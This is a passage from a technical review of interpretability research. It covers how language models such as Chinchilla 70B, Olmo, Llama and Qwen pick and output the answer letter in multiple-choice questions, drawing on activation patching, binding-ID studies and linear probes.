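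The choice of words to swap also affects which components are found. Zhang and Nanda found only one of the three name-copying heads when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every method when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters and no multiple-choice questions, but the choice of swap also affects the result in Olmo. Patching between prompts with different answer symbols picks out a later layer than patching between prompts with different option orders. The next section explains what this suggests about the two layers.

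### The Chinchilla circuit

Lieberum and colleagues applied these methods to Chinchilla 70B, averaging the net direct effect of each head and MLP over 128 prompts from six MMLU subjects. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), fewer than 1% of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. The calculation leaves out components with a consistently negative effect, so it does not identify everything that influences the letter.

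The researchers looked at where each head attends from the answer position to find out what it does. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector the head would copy from the attended token, because a head can attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it. The heads fell into four classes with no sharp boundaries between them.

| Class | Where the heads mainly attend | Probable role |
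|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | The letter of the correct option | Copy that letter to the output |
| Single letter | One particular letter | Unclear, perhaps useful only in combination |
| Uniform | All four letters about equally | Unclear |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt | Strengthen information that is already there |

The correct letter heads are the easiest to understand. One of them, head 62 in layer 40 (L40 H62), has the largest direct effect of any component. When the answer is C, it attends to the "C" in the list and raises the logit of "C". Most of the single letter heads behave similarly whichever option is correct, so they can't pick the answer by themselves. The role of the amplification heads is a guess based on their attention and their place late in the network.

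The MLPs are also specialised, which an average over all four letters would hide. Most of them strongly raise the scores of one or two letters when those are correct, and do little for the others or even lower their scores.

Nearly all the output heads attend to the letters themselves, and the model processes each letter before the text beside it. The heads therefore probably attend to the letter only to fetch the symbol for a choice the model has already made. This also counts against a mechanism in which the model carries each letter forward to its option's text, finds the correct text and copies the letter from there. Lieberum and colleagues mention one exception, which is that a letter can contain information about the options before it, so a head could in principle avoid every letter that comes after the correct option. L30 H45 may do something like this.

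### How the choice reaches the correct letter heads

To find what directs the correct letter heads to the right letter, Lieberum and colleagues used path patching on these heads' *queries*, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Six heads had the strongest effects, and L24 H18 was the most consistent. L24 H18 and two others attend from the answer position to the last tokens of the correct option's text, and the researchers call these three *content gatherers*. A content gatherer sometimes divides its attention between two options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. The other three heads attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt and resemble the amplification heads.

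The correct letter heads copy information about which letter labels an option. A large group of MLPs, mostly after layer 15, gradually strengthens this information at each letter's position, in the same way whether the option is right or wrong. Different correct letter heads rely on different MLPs, so no single component can be said to store the letter.

The findings suggest the following sequence for a question whose answer is C. L24 H18 brings information from the text of option C to the answer position. L40 H62 uses that information to attend to the letter "C", where the MLPs have prepared the symbol, and copies the symbol to the output. Lieberum and colleagues tested several but not all of these links, and present the full sequence as a hypothesis.

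To check the 45 components, the researchers patched all of them together from one prompt into another. This recovered most of the loss and most of the accuracy for the second letter, whichever of the four it was. This is the study's strongest result because it shows that the 45 components together carry nearly everything needed to change the answer. But the researchers note that this kind of patch finds a cross-section of the circuit, so it can miss equally important components that pass information to that cross-section.

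They found largely the same components on their synthetic letter-finding questions, so the circuit isn't specific to MMLU. Neel Nanda, a co-author, wrote in an informal summary that the standard methods basically kept working at this size, but the analysis took many months of manual work.

### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues also patched each of the 45 components separately, and the total effects only loosely matched the direct effects. L24 H18, for example, had a small direct effect but a very large total effect. This makes sense if it mainly controls where the correct letter heads attend, because almost all of its effect on the output would then pass through them.

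The opposite gap, where a component's total effect is much smaller than its direct effect, is harder to explain. It appeared in the two components with the largest direct effects, including L40 H62. The researchers suggest that later parts of the model may reduce logits that are too high, but did not test this. The gap could also come from mixing activations from two prompts, or from holding the normalising scale fixed when calculating the direct effects.

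On prompts where B was correct, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, meaning that patching one in from such a prompt lowered the score of "B". Lieberum and colleagues have no explanation for this. The effects also varied widely between prompts. L30 H26, for example, had a median total effect of zero but a large effect on some prompts. Later components may also have compensated for a patch, a problem that a later section covers.

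A direct effect can be misleading if later components cancel it. The researchers considered removing components with a low total effect from their list, but decided against it because the total effects were so erratic. Some of the 45 components may therefore contribute little in practice. The joint patch is evidence for the set as a whole, but not for the rank of any one component.

### Olmo, Llama and Qwen

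Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for the same kind of component in three smaller open models: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used Colors and samples of 1,000 questions each from HellaSwag and MMLU, mostly with three solved examples in the prompt.

The most detailed results are for Olmo, which has 32 layers. On Colors, patching the residual stream at the answer position left the predicted letter unchanged at every layer before 24. From layer 24 onwards, patching changed the prediction to the other prompt's letter. The switch came at the same layer on HellaSwag, although patching at layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect.

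Patching the attention and MLP outputs separately showed that the effect came mainly from attention in layer 24. The researchers then patched single heads on part of HellaSwag, starting at layer 22 because patching attention in earlier layers had no effect. One head in layer 24 produced that layer's effect.

With vocabulary projection, the correct letter's score rose most at later layers, 26 and 29. When Wiegreffe and colleagues projected the attention and MLP outputs separately, they found that attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the gap between the correct letter and the others. The MLPs raised all four letters by similar amounts, even though they have about twice as many parameters as the attention heads in each layer. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer contributed noticeably to any letter, and some of these favoured particular letters.

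The minor role of the MLPs seems to conflict with the findings on Chinchilla, where 13 of the 45 components were MLPs that favoured particular letters. The models may really differ. But Wiegreffe and colleagues averaged over correct answers, which can make an MLP that helps one letter and harms another look neutral.

### Why patching and projection give different layers

Patching the residual stream shows when the answer position first contains enough information, in any form, to determine the letter. Projection shows only information that the output matrix can already turn into a score for a letter. In Olmo, the head in layer 24 seems to write the choice in a form that doesn't yet match any letter, and later layers convert it. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this conversion takes a couple of layers.

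Patching the residual stream after layer 24, 26 or 29 changes the answer. The later layers don't stand out because the residual stream already contains the choice after layer 24. Patching each layer's attention output separately also pointed mainly to layer 24, possibly because several heads in layers 26 to 29 all convert the same choice into a letter. When the researcher replaces the output of one of these layers, the others still write the original letter.

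Chinchilla shows a similar division between components.

| | Large effect when patched | Large direct effect on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | L24 H18 | L40 H62 and other correct letter heads |
| Olmo 7B Instruct | Mainly one head in layer 24 | A few heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 |

It is tempting to call Olmo's layer 24 head a content gatherer and the later ones correct letter heads. In Chinchilla, path patching connects the two groups. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not trace such a connection in Olmo, so the comparison rests only on the similar pattern of effects. (That both heads are in layer 24 is a coincidence, since Chinchilla has 80 layers.)

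### What held across datasets and what varied

In Olmo, the important layers were much the same on Colors, HellaSwag and MMLU, although the model's accuracy varied widely across the three. They were also similar for all four letters. Llama and Qwen showed the same consistency across datasets. This suggests that each model has a general mechanism for producing the letter and uses it on both easy and hard questions. The evidence covers only questions that the models answered correctly.

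Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similar sequence in all three models. Attention in one to three middle layers determined the letter, and a small number of heads in later layers raised its score. The layers and the size of the logits varied, even between Olmo and Llama, which are similar in size and have 32 layers each. A researcher therefore can't take a layer number from one model and use it in another.

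Qwen was also biased towards "A" at layer 20, whatever the answer was. From about layer 22, it was much less biased towards any letter. Projection at layer 20 alone would have suggested that the model was about to answer "A".

### Later studies

No one seems to have published a repeat of the full Chinchilla analysis on a newer model of that size. The forum post on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct discussed earlier ranked attention heads by their contribution to the answer, but it mainly examined whether models mark each option as right or wrong. Most of the other work from 2025 and 2026 covers smaller models or related tasks.

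In the nearest parallel, *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly and added a cue towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". When the model switched to the cued option, they replaced attention head outputs at the answer position with those from the version without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many switches each one reversed, then patched the top eight together on other questions.

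Patching those eight heads undid 69% to 92% of the switches in three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B), compared with at most 8% for random sets of the same size. This is good evidence that a few heads at the answer position can determine the letter in these models too. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the largest of the five models in this test, the effect was spread over more heads, so we can't assume that a small set determines the letter in every model.

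It is unclear whether these heads also produce the letter when there is no cue. Some of them, which Gupta and colleagues call *readers*, attend mainly to the cued letter, much as Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to the correct one. Patching others, the *writers*, reverses many switches, but these heads attend mostly to other tokens. The researchers tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma 2 2B, where the writers also passed on the effect of randomly chosen heads.

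They also warn that a head may attend to a letter because the model is about to choose it. The classes of head in Chinchilla are based on attention patterns, so the same caution applies to them.

Two other studies describe heads that copy an option's label. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes "select-and-copy" heads, which pick a label by its option's meaning rather than its place in the list. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) examines questions with images. It lists the ten heads in Qwen2.5-VL that most clearly attended to one label over the others for each of several sets of labels, and four heads appear in every list. The researchers selected these heads by their attention rather than by patching, so the result shows that similar patterns exist in a newer kind of model but not that its answers depend on them.

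Mueller and colleagues' 2025 benchmark makes such work easier to repeat. It contains 260 colour questions and the ARC questions, each with fixed second prompts for patching. Of the methods they compared for finding circuits, the best were attribution methods, which estimate the importance of components without testing each one separately, and methods that train a mask to select components. These methods may eventually replace much of the manual work that the Chinchilla study required.

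### What patching the last position misses

In Olmo, patching the answer position before layer 24 doesn't change the letter. The model may still make its choice before layer 24, at an earlier token that a patch at the answer position can't affect. The head in layer 24 would then read the original choice from that token and write it over the patch. A later section examines a possible sign of this, the position signal that Wong and colleagues found at the newline after the last option.

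The same limit applies to Chinchilla. Head L24 H18 collects information from the last tokens of the correct option, but Lieberum and colleagues do not establish how the meaning of the whole option gets into those tokens or how the head finds the right option. They speculate that the answer position contains a compressed version of the question, which the head matches against each option's text.

If they are right, patching between two versions of the same question would miss this too. Both versions would have the same compressed question at the answer position, so swapping them would change nothing, even though the model needs the compressed question to find the answer.

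## Testing whether those components track position, letter or content

Patching and direct effects show that head L40 H62 in Chinchilla helps produce the correct letter, but they don't show how the head finds it. When the answer is C, the head could attend to the "C" in the list because it marks the third option, because it is the letter "C", or because of the option's text. The head's attention pattern on an ordinary prompt is the same in each case.

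Researchers change the prompt to distinguish between position, letter and content. In the cup question, "green" is the second option and the answer is B. The table shows how each change should affect the information that directs the head's attention.

| Change to the prompt | If it tracks position | If it tracks the letter | If it tracks content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move "green" to third place | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
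| Relabel the options Q, Z, R, X | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| Relabel the options 1, 2, 3, 4 | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| Separate the options with semicolons | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Changing the separators is a control. If it makes a difference, the component depends on the prompt's layout, and none of the three explanations (position, letter or content) is complete. Letters and numbers need separate tests because a component may work with any capital letter but not with digits. A component may also carry a mixture of position and letter, in which case relabelling changes only part of the information.

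### Three dimensions in the correct letter heads

An attention head compares a *query* vector at its own position with a *key* vector at each position it can attend to. The larger their dot product, the more attention that position gets. Lieberum and colleagues collected these vectors for each correct letter head over 1,024 MMLU prompts, taking the query from the last token and the keys from the four answer letters. They split each vector into its mean over all prompts ($\mu$) and a remainder ($\delta$):

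$$q \cdot k = (q_\mu + q_\delta) \cdot (k_\mu + k_\delta)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The mean key $k_\mu$ is the same for all four letters, so the two terms containing it can't favour one letter over another. If the model marked the correct option at its letter, a fixed query could find the mark, and $q_\mu \cdot k_\delta$ could identify the answer. But only $q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$ carried significant information about the correct letter, so the correct letter heads seem to need a query that already specifies which option to look for. The researchers suspect that the mean query separates labels from all other tokens, because the heads attend almost only to labels.

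They then applied *singular value decomposition* to the query and key remainders together to find the directions along which these vectors vary most. Three directions captured about 65% to 80% of the variance in every correct letter head. Keeping only these three directions in the queries and keys hardly changed the heads' direct effect on the letter. Patching attention patterns from one prompt into another worked as well with the three-dimensional vectors as with the full ones.

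It makes sense that three dimensions are enough for four options, since four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. In L40 H62, the keys form four clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the cluster of the correct letter. The queries are less cleanly separated than the keys, which may reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer. In each of the heads, the cluster centres of at least two letters overlap considerably.

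An invented example shows how such a head picks a letter. Suppose the keys for the four labels are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the query for "second option" is (1, −1, −1). The query's dot products with the keys are −1, 3, −1 and −1. If we ignore all other tokens and the usual scaling, softmax gives the second label 95% of the attention.

The prompts covered many questions with different option texts, so the four clusters are very unlikely to represent content. They could represent position or letter, because every prompt listed A, B, C and D in that order.

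### Changing the labels and separators in Chinchilla

To separate position from letter, Lieberum and colleagues kept the three dimensions they had found with ordinary prompts and tested them on changed ones.

| Change | Result with the three dimensions |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons instead of newlines | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
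| Numbers 1 to 4 | The heads barely contributed, and the model did poorly even without patching |

The result for random letters doesn't fit the idea that the three dimensions encode only position, because new letters should then make no difference. It also doesn't fit the idea that they encode only the identity of the letters A to D, because they should then recover almost nothing.

The vectors show a similar mixture. With random letters, the keys and queries of L40 H62 still pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter. In the invented example, halving the lengths of the query and the keys divides every dot product by four, which reduces the second label's share of the attention from 95% to 48%. A head's query and keys can therefore point in the right directions for "second option" while the head still attends too weakly to the second label.

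The number test is harder to interpret. The researchers had to change the layout, because "(1)" is a single token in Chinchilla, and count "one" as an answer alongside "1". In an informal check, the heads barely attended to the number labels, although the information they would have copied from them seemed intact. This shows that the heads aren't a general mechanism for lists. It is weaker evidence of what the three dimensions encode for letters, since the model hardly used these heads with numbers.

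For these reasons, Lieberum and colleagues call "Nth item in a list" only a partial explanation. Part of the subspace may encode particular letters, or the subspace may encode only position, but less strongly in unfamiliar lists, because the model saw "A, B, C, D" far more often in training than "X, P, B, G". Their tests don't show which is correct, but they partly rule out a third possibility, that the query specifies a token's absolute place in the prompt, such as "token 110". The patches worked between prompts of different lengths, where the labels were in different places.

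Singular value decomposition finds the directions with the most variation in ordinary prompts, so it can miss a direction that matters mainly for other labels. Repeating the decomposition on prompts with random letters would show whether the position signal is weaker for those prompts or lies partly in other dimensions.

### The late switch to unusual letters in Olmo and Qwen

Wiegreffe and colleagues followed the letter scores from layer to layer in prompts whose options were labelled Q, Z, R and X. In Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the middle layers first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although even the solved examples in the prompt used Q, Z, R and X. The models then switched abruptly to the correct set of letters, Olmo at layer 29 of 32 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. The same happened when the labels were O, E, B and P.

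Patching gave a similar result in Olmo. Activations from a Q/Z/R/X prompt decisively raised the new letter's score only from layer 29 onwards, whereas activations from a prompt with the options in a different order changed the answer from layer 24. The researchers suggest that this late switch could explain why some models struggle with unusual labels.

When the options were labelled 1, 2, 3 and 4, the scores of A to D stayed negligible in every layer. But when the researchers patched from a prompt with letters into one with numbers, keeping the correct option in the same place, layer 29 was again the important one. They suggest this may be because layer 24 encodes the position of the correct option and layer 29 encodes the token that labels it.

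Suppose the correct option is second in both prompts, labeled "2" in the prompt being patched and "B" in the other. Patching after layer 24 leaves the encoded position unchanged, so the model still answers "2". By layer 29, the activation contains the symbol itself, so patching there inserts "B".

This fits the patching results well, but the projections suggest that it is incomplete. If the activations between layers 24 and 29 encoded only position, A to D should appear equally often with letter labels and number labels. They appear only with unusual letters, so the model must also have some information about the kind of label by then. Later sections cover two other kinds of evidence, classifiers tested on shuffled labels and a test for a position pointer in the MIB benchmark.

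### Binding IDs

Linking an option to its label is one case of a more general problem. If a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model has to keep the two pairs apart to answer a question about Bob. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models do this, mainly in LLaMA 30B. They propose that the model adds a matching tag, a *binding ID*, to both members of a pair. For a name $e$ and a country $a$ in pair $k$, the activations are

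$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f$ represents the word and $b$ represents the tag. When a question mentions Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the tags of the first and second pairs by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags without changing the words. Swapping only the countries' tags reduced accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now linked each person to the other country. Swapping the names' tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

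The tags don't simply encode where a word is in the text. Feng and Steinhardt changed the positional information in the activations so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, and this barely affected the answers' probabilities. The tags also carried over between tasks. Tags from sentences about people and their favourite fruit gave 80% accuracy on a version of the capitals task with three pairs, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing.

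### Ordering IDs and an example of lookup

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, investigated what the tags contain. They define an item's *ordering ID* as its place in the input order, whether or not the text relates it to anything else. Their prompts listed seven objects in seven boxes. One began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, they found a direction along which the activations of the box names were arranged by ordering ID.

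They then moved the activation of "Z" along this direction. After one step the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps the map. The method was imprecise, and three steps gave the map again instead of the coat in the fourth box. This is probably because each ordering ID covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size may stay within one range or skip the next. On average, though, each object's score was highest at about the matching number of steps. This is good evidence that the model uses order to retrieve the object, because the researchers changed the answer without changing the text.

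In Llama, the ordering IDs lie along a line, while the keys in Chinchilla's L40 H62 form a tetrahedron. Neighbouring items on a line are easier to confuse, whereas the corners of a tetrahedron are all equally far apart. The two results are compatible because the first is about the residual stream at the box names and the second is about the keys of one head. A head could turn positions on a line into more distinct keys.

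Applied to a multiple-choice question with the options Q. white, Z. green, R. black and X. pink, lookup by position would work as follows:

1. The model gives both "Z" and "green" the ordering ID for "second".
2. The question states that the cup is green. An attention head finds "green" in the list and copies its ordering ID to the answer position.
3. Another head uses this ID as its query, which matches the key at "Z".
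4. That head copies the symbol "Z" to the output.

Replacing "second" with "third" after step 2 should change the answer to "R". Changing the label from "Z" to "B" should affect only the symbol copied in step 4. The Chinchilla results support a sequence like this for the labels A to D, in which content gatherers do step 2 and correct letter heads do steps 3 and 4. The weaker results for random letters suggest that the model's actual queries or keys also depend on the label.

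### Position as one of several cues

Order isn't always enough to retrieve the right item. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters combine three cues. They used pairs of prompts in which each cue leads to a different answer. In one example, the original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They patched the last token's residual stream from the second prompt into the original.

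| Cue | What the patch carries over | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A direct pointer to "pie" | Pie |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional cue determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, although many other answers came from nearby groups. The researchers modelled the score of the item in group $i$ as a sum of the three cues:

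$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive cues point to. The positional cue is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups, while the other two cues each raise the score of only one group. The weights $w$ and the width $\sigma$ come from the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma's probabilities. A model that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability.

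A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself, so the researchers patched activations from a prompt whose answer was "cod" into one that didn't mention cod. Patching at the layer just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", presumably because the word wasn't in the second prompt to be retrieved, but patching one layer later did. Gemma therefore seems to identify the item and then retrieve the word, much as Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest for Olmo.

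Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that position explains retrieval well for lists of two or three groups. A question with four options is only slightly longer, so the weakness of position in the middle of long lists may matter little here. The order within each option may matter more. The label "Z" comes before "green", so causal masking prevents it from holding information about "green", which rules out the lexical cue. When the word to retrieve came first in its group, Gemma relied on the reflexive cue as well as position. In a multiple-choice question, the reflexive cue would be a pointer to the label itself, and combining it with position could look like the partly letter-specific behaviour in Chinchilla. This is only an analogy, because none of the Gur-Arieh prompts described here had labelled options.

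*Mixing Mechanisms* patched the whole residual stream, but a similar mixture appears in single attention heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) examines nine heads that often attend to the correct box in a task like Dai and colleagues'. It separates the part of the heads' queries and keys that encodes order from the part that encodes the identity of the item in the question. Changing both parts shifted the heads' attention more than changing only one.

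Order can also have more than one dimension. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies texts that give several facts about each entity. It describes a subspace of the models' activations that encodes one index for the entity and another for the relation, like the row and column of a table. Patching activations in this subspace changed the models' answers systematically.

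### An exception in multiple-choice questions

Feng and Steinhardt found that binding IDs did not explain how Tulu 13B, an instruction-tuned model, did a multiple-choice task. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The options came before the review, so the model had to link each label to its option before it had the information to choose between them.

In one prompt, "Negative" was labelled C and "Positive" was labelled A, and in the other the labels were swapped. The researchers copied activations from the end of each option line in one prompt to the same place in the other, which almost completely switched the model's answers to the other labelling. For "Negative", it was enough to copy the activations at the fragment "ative" and the whitespace after it.

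If the model used binding IDs, this patch would do nothing, because both prompts have the same word in the same place and therefore the same tag. The activations at the end of the option must have contained the label itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*.

In Chinchilla, by contrast, the output heads get the letter from the label. The difference may come from the model or from the unusual prompt, which had only two options and put them before the text to classify. But because the label comes before the option's text, any model could in principle carry the label forward this way. Information at an option boundary may therefore include the letter as well as the option's content or position.

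## Finding the choice before the answer position

Patching only the answer position would miss any judgement the model makes at the end of an option. Wong and colleagues looked for such judgements at the option boundaries and at the tokens between the last option and the answer. They used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

The experiments used 100 colour questions about "this object" and 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy. The options have the form "(A) white" and the prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the answer position is the opening bracket.

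### A score for each option

Wong and colleagues first plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variance. On the colour questions, the activations at the newline after a correct option were separate from those after a wrong one. This separation may only reflect a repeated word, because the correct colour is the only option that also appears in the question. Word matching helps less on ARC-Easy, where the plots separated correct from wrong options less cleanly and only in some layers.

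To measure the difference, they trained a *linear probe* on the residual stream $r$ at the newline that ends each option:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top r + b)$$

Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat{y}$, which lies between 0 and 1, is high for the correct option and low for the other three. Each layer has its own probe, which scores all four options.

The researchers trained the probe on 90% of ARC-Easy and tested it on the rest, keeping all four options of each question on the same side of the split. A question's options share most of their context, so their activations are similar. If some were in the training data and others in the test data, the test wouldn't show how well the probe works on new questions.

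Plain accuracy would be misleading here, since a probe that rejects every option is right 75% of the time. Wong and colleagues used two other measures:

- *ROC-AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right option gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, from any question. Guessing gives 0.5.
- *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of questions in which the right option has the highest score of the four. Guessing gives 25%.

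Top-1 accuracy and AUC can differ. Suppose the right option scores 0.9 in one question, against 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the wrong ones, and 0.5 in another, against 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Top-1 accuracy is 100%. But the right option that scored 0.5 scores higher than only three of the six wrong options across both questions, so the AUC is 9 out of 12, or 0.75. A probe like this ranks the options within a question well, but no single threshold would separate right from wrong across questions.

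Both measures were low in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and stayed high to the end. The probes also worked on the colour questions without retraining. AUC and top-1 accuracy both reached 1.0 in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen.

The success on ARC-Easy is good evidence that something related to correctness can be read at the boundaries. The perfect transfer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a direction that partly encodes "this option fits the words of the question" would help on ARC-Easy and could be enough by itself for the colour questions. Colour questions that mention a second colour, such as "This object is white and its box is grey. What color is this object?", would be a harder test.

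### The correct option or the model's choice

It isn't clear what the probes learned to predict. Wong and colleagues define the label as 1 for the correct option, but elsewhere they describe the target as the option the model will select. When they explain top-1 accuracy, they treat "the true correct option" and the model's output as the same thing. They are also inconsistent about the four-way probe described below, writing in one passage that it predicts the correct option and in another that it predicts the symbol the model outputs.

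The two targets are the same whenever the model answers correctly. The test set has about 237 questions, so if a model got 90% right, the targets would differ on only about 24. A probe that predicted one target perfectly would still score 90% on the other, so high accuracy doesn't show which one the activations represent.

Only questions that the model gets wrong can show whether the probe tracks the correct option or the option the model chooses. If the probe favours the correct option on those questions, the boundary holds information that the model fails to use. If it favours the model's choice, it reflects the model's own judgement, right or wrong. Below, "correctness score" means the value along the probe's direction, whichever it tracks.

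### The winner's position after the last option

Making a choice requires comparing the four separate scores, so Wong and colleagues trained a different probe on the tokens after the last option: the newlines, "Answer", the colon and the opening bracket. This probe has four outputs, one each for A, B, C and D.

At the newlines, it identified the winner with high accuracy in the middle layers, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the answer prefix, its accuracy was low until the later layers and then rose sharply.

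Shuffling the labels shows whether the probe's second output stands for second place or for the letter B. When the cup question is relabelled "C. white, A. green, D. black, B. pink", a probe that follows position should still give its second output for green, while one that follows the letter should give its first, because green is now labelled A.

| Where the probe reads | Scored by position | Scored by letter |
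|---|---|---|
| Newlines after the last option | High in the middle layers | Low in all layers |
| Near the opening bracket | Low in the late layers | Close to perfect in the late layers |

When the options are randomly relabelled, a probe that reads only position still picks the right letter about a quarter of the time, so we'd expect low accuracy by letter at the newlines.

Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select a winner "in content space" and later connect it to a symbol. "Position" is more exact than "content", because the option texts differ from question to question and a probe with four fixed outputs can't be decoding them. It can decode an option's place in the list, much like the ordering IDs of the previous section.

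The probe's accuracy at the newlines falls again in the later layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that attention heads have by then copied the winner to the answer prefix, so it no longer has to be stored at the newlines. That may be right, but the fall alone is weak evidence, because the late layers at any token also prepare the prediction of the next token. Here the next token is the word "Answer", and preparing that prediction could overwrite the signal whether or not any head has copied it.

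### Patching along a probe direction

To test whether the models use the correctness score, Wong and colleagues changed only that score and left the rest of the activation alone. With $w$ scaled to length 1, the scores in the clean and corrupted runs are

$$s_{\text{clean}} = w^\top r_{\text{clean}}, \qquad s_{\text{corr}} = w^\top r_{\text{corr}}$$

and the patched activation is

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{corr}} + (s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corr}})\,w$$

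In an invented example, activations have two dimensions and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the clean activation is (3, 1) and the corrupted one is (1, −2), their scores are 2.6 and −1.0. The patch adds 3.6 times $w$ to the corrupted activation, which gives (3.16, 0.88). This raises its score to 2.6, the clean score, and leaves its component at right angles to $w$ unchanged. No smaller change to the corrupted activation would produce that score.

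The researchers made the corrupted prompts in two ways, either by swapping the label of the correct option with another option's label or by swapping the option's text with another's. For the cup question, this gives:

| Prompt | Options as printed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A. white, B. green, C. black, D. pink | B |
| Labels swapped | A. white, C. green, B. black, D. pink | C |
| Texts swapped | A. white, B. black, C. green, D. pink | C |

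Patching at the option boundaries also requires a rule for matching the boundaries in one prompt to those in the other. *Content-aligned* patching takes the value at the newline after "green" and inserts it at the newline after "green" in the other prompt. *Symbol-aligned* patching inserts it at the newline after whichever option now has the label B, which is "black" in both corrupted prompts. The researchers applied the same rule to the other option in the swap.

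The table gives faithfulness, measured with the logit of the clean answer (here "B"). The last column gives results for patches that replaced the whole activation at the same newlines.

| Model | Corrupted prompt | Alignment | Probe direction only | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Labels swapped | Content | −0.01 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Labels swapped | Symbol | 0.870 | 0.937 |
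| Llama 3.2 3B | Texts swapped | Content | −0.281 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Texts swapped | Symbol | 0.747 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3 8B | Labels swapped | Content | 0.047 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3 8B | Labels swapped | Symbol | 0.450 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3 8B | Texts swapped | Content | −0.003 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3 8B | Texts swapped | Symbol | 0.380 | 0.910 |

In Llama, changing one direction out of several thousand at two newlines restores 75% to 87% of the logit difference. This is strong evidence that the model's output depends on the information there. The effect in Qwen is about half as large.

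### Why symbol alignment works

These results seem to conflict with the four-way probe. After the last option, the probe reads the winning option's position, not its letter, but the patches work when the researchers align them by letter. Wong and colleagues take the patching results as a sign that the boundary states contain a small component tied to the symbol, perhaps one that later attention heads use to find the right letter.

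A simpler explanation doesn't require the probe direction to encode the symbol. "Green" is the correct answer in all three prompts, so the newline after "green" should have a high correctness score in each. A content-aligned patch then replaces the high score after "green" with another high score and the low score after "black" with another low one, so faithfulness should be close to zero. A symbol-aligned patch gives "black" the high score and "green" the low one. If the model outputs the letter of the option with the highest score, it will now output "B", which is the letter beside "black" and also the clean answer.

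| Alignment | Score after "green" | Score after "black" | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Stays high | Stays low | C, as before the patch |
| Symbol | High to low | Low to high | B |

Under this explanation, the patching and four-way probe results are consistent. The patches change which option appears correct, and the answer letter changes with it because the model looks up that option's label. The results don't show that the correctness score is tied to any particular letter.

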